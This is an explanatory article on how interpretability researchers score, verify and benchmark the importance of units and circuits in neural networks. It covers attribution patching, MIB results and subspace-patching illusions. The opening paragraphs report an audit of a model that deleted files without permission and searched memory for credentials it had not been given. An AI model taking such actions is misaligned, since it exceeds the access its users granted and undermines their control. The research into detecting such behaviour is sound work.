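To find out what influenced destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic tested a large panel of candidates whose interpretations seemed relevant. The panel included latents as well as directions for emotions and personality traits. The researchers cut real transcripts just before the destructive action, steered the model with each candidate and sampled new continuations. This method measures effects directly, but it can only find causes that are on the panel. According to the card, the researchers identified causally important latents by gradient attribution only "in some cases". For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had also experimented with attribution graphs, which select features by their influence on the output.

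The effect of steering sometimes varied in ways that a single score could not capture. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. Steering towards a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse the task more often, and steering away from it made the model continue the task by ordinary means, so both reduced this behaviour. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such latents increased the misaligned action, but stronger steering suppressed it. A first-order score has one sign, and a test at one strength gives one result, so either could misclassify these latents.

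Anthropic also found no clear correlation between the latents' steering effects and how much their activations changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had predicted that comparing activations would identify even fewer causal latents after broad training than after narrow fine-tuning, because many unrelated latents would change too. Anthropic's result fits that prediction, but the latents' effects also changed during post-training, which makes a correlation harder to find.

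Audits that compare two models can also select features from the weights of a shared dictionary, where each feature has a direction in each model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* describes work (2026) that applies a threshold to the difference in length between a feature's two directions. A feature with a length of 1 in one model and 0.05 in the other would count as specific to the first. Researchers then check the selected features by steering and ablation, since a feature can be specific to one model without causing a behaviour.

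Some steering methods also still select latents by activation. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) subtracts each latent's average activation on neutral texts from its average on texts that show a behaviour, then builds a steering direction from the latents with the largest differences.

### A procedure in four steps

The example with 120,000 units and 100 pairs of prompts can show how the parts fit together.

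1. **Screen all the units.** Before looking at any scores, choose the output score, the contrast and the rule for averaging. Then run attribution patching, which takes 300 passes, and keep 500 units. Most places can go to the largest averages of either sign, with some reserved for units that have a very large score on a few prompts or that track the behaviour closely.

2. **Verify by intervention.** Patch each of the 500 units on all 100 pairs, which takes 50,000 passes, and keep the 100 with the largest measured effects. As with AtP\*, this removes units whose estimates were too high. If the aim is to control the model, steer at several strengths as well. If the units may back each other up, also patch them in groups.

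3. **Test on new prompts.** Some units reach the top of any list by luck. Suppose 2 million latents had no effect and their average scores contained only independent errors that followed a bell curve. The largest average would typically be about five standard errors above zero, and the 100th largest almost four. Patching the 100 chosen units on 100 new pairs, including the runs needed to record their activations, takes 10,200 passes. The effects to report are the ones on the new pairs.

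4. **Sample the discarded units.** Patch 300 of them at random on the original pairs, which takes 30,000 passes. If none has an effect above the chosen cut-off, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded units do. But 1% of 119,500 is still almost 1,200 units, so it is worth patching extra units from just below the cut-off, or larger random subsets as Kramár and colleagues do. If an important unit turns up, find out whether saturation, cancellation or averaging hid it, and repeat the screen with that problem corrected.

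The four steps take 90,500 passes, most of them for interventions. At ten passes a second, that is about two and a half hours, compared with 14 days for patching everything. Guided-AP could use the exact measurements from the second step to correct the estimates for unpatched units.

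## How can an importance score be checked?

Screening units with gradients and then patching the highest-scoring ones treats the effect of patching as the correct score. This is fine if the question is what patching a unit would do, but circular if the question is whether the unit contributed to the output, because patching is itself one of the methods that need checking.

### Why there is no answer key

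Researchers can read every weight and activation in a trained network and compute the exact effect of any intervention. But they can't determine by measurement which of these effects counts as a unit's importance. Training also leaves no record of what each unit is for, so there is no intended role to check a score against.

Even the small network has more than one correct circuit for the inputs x = 0 and x = 1. At both inputs, h1 and h3 give the correct F when h2 is fixed at 0, and h2 and h3 give it when h1 is fixed at 0. The two circuits share only h3. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call such problems non-identifiable because even unlimited data wouldn't single out one circuit. The same seems to happen in language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which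 several circuits with little overlap supported the same task.

Circuits that researchers worked out by hand can't serve as ground truth for importance scores. Researchers found most of them by patching, so comparing scores against them favours methods that resemble patching. Some also reproduce the model poorly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a published circuit for completing Python documentation while the rest of the model received activations from other prompts. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time.

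### Seven scores for three units

The table collects the small network's scores at x = 1, with x = 0 as the baseline.

| Score | h1 | h2 | h3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 2 | How large is the unit's value? |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | How much would F fall without the unit? |
| Adding to the baseline | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | How far does the unit alone move F from its baseline value? |
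| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | How much would F fall without the unit if its current slope held all the way? |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | What is the average slope on the way from the baseline? |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | How much of the change in F passed through the unit on the way? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | How much does the unit add on average over all orders of joining? |

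All of these scores are correct. Removing h1 gives it a score of 0 because h2 is still active, while adding h1 to the baseline gives it a score of 1 because h2 is inactive. Conductance and the Shapley value average over the situations between these two. Internal influence differs from conductance only for h3, which changes by 2 while the other units change by 1.

Some of the agreements are accidental. Gradient times activation matches removal because removing any single unit doesn't cross a point where F's slope changes. Conductance matches the Shapley value because h1 and h2 rise together. These two scores can differ when units rise at different rates.

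Any test of a score also asks one of these questions, and it will mark down a method that correctly answers another.

### Agreement with single ablations

The most direct test compares each unit's score with the measured effect of ablating or patching that unit alone. Zhang and Wang call activation patching the gold standard for this purpose, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judged relevance patching by its correlation with activation patching. This is the right test for a method meant to approximate patching.

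As a test of contribution, single ablation favours methods designed to estimate its effect. That is why gradient times activation beat conductance in the tests on photographs and sentences. The test also misses redundancy, because it counts a score of 0 as fully correct for both h1 and h2. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. If only one soldier had not fired, the prisoner would still have died, so each soldier seems innocent when judged this way.

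A high correlation with single ablations can also hide a disagreement. In the small network, each unit's conductance is 0.5 plus twice its removal effect, so the correlation between the two scores is 1. Yet h1 has a removal effect of zero, while its conductance is half of the credit for reaching the cap. The average size of the differences between the scores would reveal this. If the replacement value inserts false information, as Li and Janson found for most kinds of ablation, a score also does better on the test by reproducing that error.

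### Deleting the top units or keeping only them

Two other tests change many units at once. In a deletion test, the researcher removes units in order of rank and records how fast the output falls. In a faithfulness test, the researcher ablates all but the top units and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

The two tests can support different rankings of the same units. Suppose the output is min(h1 + h2, 1) + 0.4·h4 and all three units equal 1, so the full output is 1.4. Removing the units one at a time gives effects of 0 for h1, 0 for h2 and 0.4 for h4, so h4 ranks first. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so h4 ranks last.

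| Test | Ranked by removal: h4, h1, h2 | Ranked by Shapley value: h1, h2, h4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after deleting the top unit | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fall in output after deleting the top two | 0.4 | 1 |
| Output with only the top unit | 0.4 | 1 |
| Output with only the top two | 1.4 | 1 |

Deleting the top two units favours the Shapley ranking, which puts both members of the backup pair at the top. Keeping only the top two favours the removal ranking, because the second member of the pair adds nothing to a network that already has the first. Both results reverse when only one unit is deleted or kept.

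In general, a method does better on the deletion test if it lists all the backups of an important unit, which favors scores based on joint removal. Listing one member of each redundant group improves results on the faithfulness test. This favors methods that choose a whole set at once, especially those trained to preserve the model's output with few units. Both tests check only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the results.

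A deletion test also provides little information about how to rank the remaining units once the network stops working, which soon happens with Inception-v3.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can also test a scoring method on networks built with a known mechanism. Tracr turns a program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that each contain a specified circuit. Researchers can check whether the method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

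The main advantage of this grade is that it doesn't depend on how the researcher ablates units, though it does depend on how the designer drew the circuit. Geng and colleagues had to convert InterpBench's circuits from lists of components into lists of connections, and found that copying the listed connections could leave out part of what the components do. A method therefore has an advantage if it scores the same kind of unit the designer used to describe the circuit. Built networks may also have fewer backups and shared neurons than naturally trained ones, so success on them is encouraging but may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

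Planted circuits can also be used to check whether the other tests are reliable. In ten InterpBench models, Geng and colleagues used integrated gradients to find circuits with as many connections as the planted ones. They then measured how often each circuit agreed with the full model when the rest of the model received activations from other prompts. On average, the circuits found by integrated gradients agreed with the full model more often than the planted circuit did in nine models, and equally often in the tenth. In one model, they agreed 100% of the time, compared with 97.78% for the planted circuit. Almost none of them can have been identical to the planted circuit, since the comparison counted each distinct circuit only once. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful on the test prompts without being the mechanism the designer planted.

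### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because researchers had been evaluating each new method in their own way. Its circuit track covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The test replaces the activations of components outside the circuit with those from a fixed counterfactual prompt paired with each original prompt.

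Each method scores the model's connections or components, and the benchmark uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It measures faithfulness on the same scale as before, with 0 for ablating everything and 1 for the full model. The output score is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. In the small network, h1 alone gives F = 1, twice the full network's 0.5, because h3 is missing. Whether exceeding 1 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues report two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and lower is better.

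| Order in which units enter | Faithfulness with 0, 1, 2 and 3 units | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 |

A ranking does better on CPR if it leaves h3 until last, because h3 lowers the output. It does better on CMD if it includes h3 early, because the network uses h3. Methods that rank units by signed score therefore have an advantage on CPR, and methods that rank them by the score's absolute value have an advantage on CMD.

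The next table gives CMD for some of the methods and tasks. The last column gives the AUROC on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for indirect objects. Lower CMD and higher AUROC are better.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, colours | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, ARC Challenge | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
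| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | not run | 0.74 |
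| Attribution patching, components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients along the input path did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Plain attribution patching was often close, and did better on the hardest science questions. Scoring whole components did much worse, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small.

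Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 and among the worst on Qwen, although it measures each connection's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of individual connections imperfectly predict what happens when many are ablated together. The result on the planted circuit is harder to explain, because too few examples would add noise and move the AUROC towards 0.5. It was 0.28, which means the planted connections tended to rank below the others.

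Scores also tend to do better on the benchmark when they use the same kind of replacement as its evaluation. On GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with activations from matched prompts but 0.29 with mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark evaluates circuits with matched prompts. On the planted circuit, which is graded without ablation, mean activations did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. So the large gap on GPT-2 isn't good evidence that matched prompts find the true mechanism more reliably.

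### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. Their CPR on GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients along the input path. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples. Their CMD was the best or tied for best on several pairs of task and model, including 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen. But on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with about 0.14 for integrated gradients.

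Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output. On the same task, their method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Nearly every serious method now gets 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2, so the GPT-2 results no longer distinguish good methods from one another, and failures on other models are more informative.

Edin and colleagues report the best result so far on the circuit track, from the public test set. Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass to account for units that act together. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three positions, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If we suppress the first position, the head moves its weight to the second, and its output is still 1. The slope for the strength of a match is

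s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

where s is the list of attention weights and g_k is the slope of the output with respect to weight k. Here g is 1, 1 and 0, so the slope for the first position is almost 0. GIM flattens the weights during the backward pass only. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the slope is 0.4 · 0.2 · 1 = 0.08, and the position gets some credit. A score that anticipates joint ablation should do well on a test that ablates most of the network at once, so GIM's result supports it for finding circuits more than for predicting single ablations.

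*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) applies the benchmark's measure to a new behaviour, in which an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. In four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, integrated gradients on connections had a CPR of 0.92 to 0.97, and attribution patching on components had 0.36 to 0.67. The paper caps faithfulness at 1, so these figures aren't comparable with the benchmark's.

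### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is reliably the better one. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for one task, the correct answer) on 100 others. The circuits came from four automatic search methods on four language tasks. When the rest of the model received activations from other prompts in both measurements, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measurement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

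Most of these errors were small. The preferred circuit was worse by 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Each test prompt was run three times with different replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, this difference is about three to six answers out of 300. Different prompts and a different measure can be expected to produce some reversals of that size.

Zero ablation produced much larger errors. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the planted circuit with edited versions of the same size. Faithfulness under zero ablation was higher for the worse circuit in 71.7% of these comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. When activations from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons. The check of the circuits' answers also used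 activations from other prompts, so it favours that kind of replacement. But the planted circuit was nearly always right in that check, which is a good reason to distrust the zero-ablation scores here.

Geng and colleagues' proposed explanation is that units inside a circuit also depend on signals from outside it, and the replacements disturb those signals. They took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and for 96 pairs at least one corrected the ranking on both sets. With that many attempts, close pairs may have been easy to reverse, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

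### The same method, different circuits

A score should also stay similar when a researcher repeats the analysis with slightly different prompts. Méloux and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. When they patched every connection of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the variation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already differ between prompts.

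Méloux and colleagues ran the whole circuit search 100 times, each time on a new sample drawn from the same prompts. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.80 with paraphrased prompts and 0.79 with new prompts generated for the same task. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

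Changing the settings had a larger effect. For a task in which Llama has to name a year later than a given one, two versions of integrated gradients found circuits with 28 and 10 connections, only three of which were in both (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to choose one over the other, although the second is smaller.

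For indirect objects, however, the circuits in this comparison had three to twelve connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour can be expected to differ from each other, so the instability may be due more to the size of the circuits than to the scores.

The circuit found also depends on how the reference input is defined. When Méloux and colleagues created reference inputs by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words, different amounts of noise led to different circuits in GPT-2 small. A unit that matters for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one, so this disagreement isn't simply an error. But a published circuit applies to a particular contrast between original and reference inputs, and should be reported with it.

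Some of the instability comes from the estimates and can be reduced. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, a method whose circuits were about as faithful as those of integrated gradients and at least as stable under resampling. It also reports that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. If so, an average over templates may describe a circuit that the model never uses, and better estimates won't fix that. Stability is also an imperfect check, because a method that always returned the most active units in a network might be very stable and still wrong.

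### Finding a fact and editing it

If a score correctly identifies the layer where a network stores a fact, it seems that editing the weights in that layer should change the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this with causal tracing, a form of denoising. Causal tracing adds noise to the codes for the subject of a fact, such as the name of a landmark, and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. Earlier researchers had used this method to argue that MLP layers near the middle of a language model store facts, and had successfully edited facts in those layers.

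Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect of each layer for many facts in the language model GPT-J. They also edited the facts at different layers and recorded how well each edit worked. The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little, and the number of the edited layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Among the other kinds of edit they tried, only one had success that was noticeably related to the tracing effect. It trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing, and even there the layer number was the better predictor.

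An edit can change the output through a part of the network that did not produce the original output. In the small network, we can lower F from 0.5 to 0 at x = 1 by doubling the weight of h3 from 0.25 to 0.5, although h3 did nothing to raise F. We could also take a spare unit that is 0 on every input and train it to add −0.5.

The result is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but weaker evidence that tracing misidentifies the activations that carry the fact. It does remove one argument for tracing, because a successful edit at a traced layer is little evidence that tracing found the right place if edits at other layers also succeed. Locating components before updating them remains common, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes versions that use circuit discovery to locate them.

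### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason when the unit is a direction that a researcher has trained to control the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem, which can occur in a network with just three hidden units. Suppose that for every input x, the units are a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the output is 2b + c. The network computes its output through c. It doesn't use a, and b is dormant, meaning that changing b would change the output, but b stays at 0 on every input.

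At x = 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we patch the direction halfway between a and b, (0.71, 0.71, 0), using x = 0 as the reference. The activation's projection on this direction falls from 0.71 to 0, which lowers both a and b by 0.5. The activations become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output is 2 · (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the same as for the reference input. The patch looks completely successful, although c, which produces the entire output in the normal network, hasn't changed.

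The patch works because a carries the information about x and b affects the output. Patching a alone does nothing because no later step uses it, and patching b alone does nothing because b is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models, both for indirect objects and for factual recall. They also linked these directions to a common way of editing facts, which would help explain why edits can succeed at layers that don't store the fact. They show a case on the indirect-object task where earlier analysis of the circuit supports the direction that subspace patching finds, and they don't reject the method altogether.

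In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the original paper's definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point has some force, because networks spread information over many neurons, so a good direction may well include some that later layers ignore. But this doesn't justify the direction in the example, whose whole effect passes through a unit that is never active on natural inputs. Patching the direction's parts separately, or comparing b's new value with its normal range, would reveal the problem.

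Trained directions have since done well on the benchmark's other track, which tests whether features carry a particular intermediate result. One such result is the position of the right answer in the easier ARC questions. Swapping trained directions for this position between prompts produced the predicted output in Gemma 76% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons. Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons on this track. However, these scores count correct outputs, and the patch in the three-unit network would also count as correct.

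In a later experiment with planted pathways, Liu and Chen examined the route as well as the output. Their results suggest that the danger is real but may be uncommon in natural networks. A researcher can test for it by patching again while holding later neurons within their usual range.
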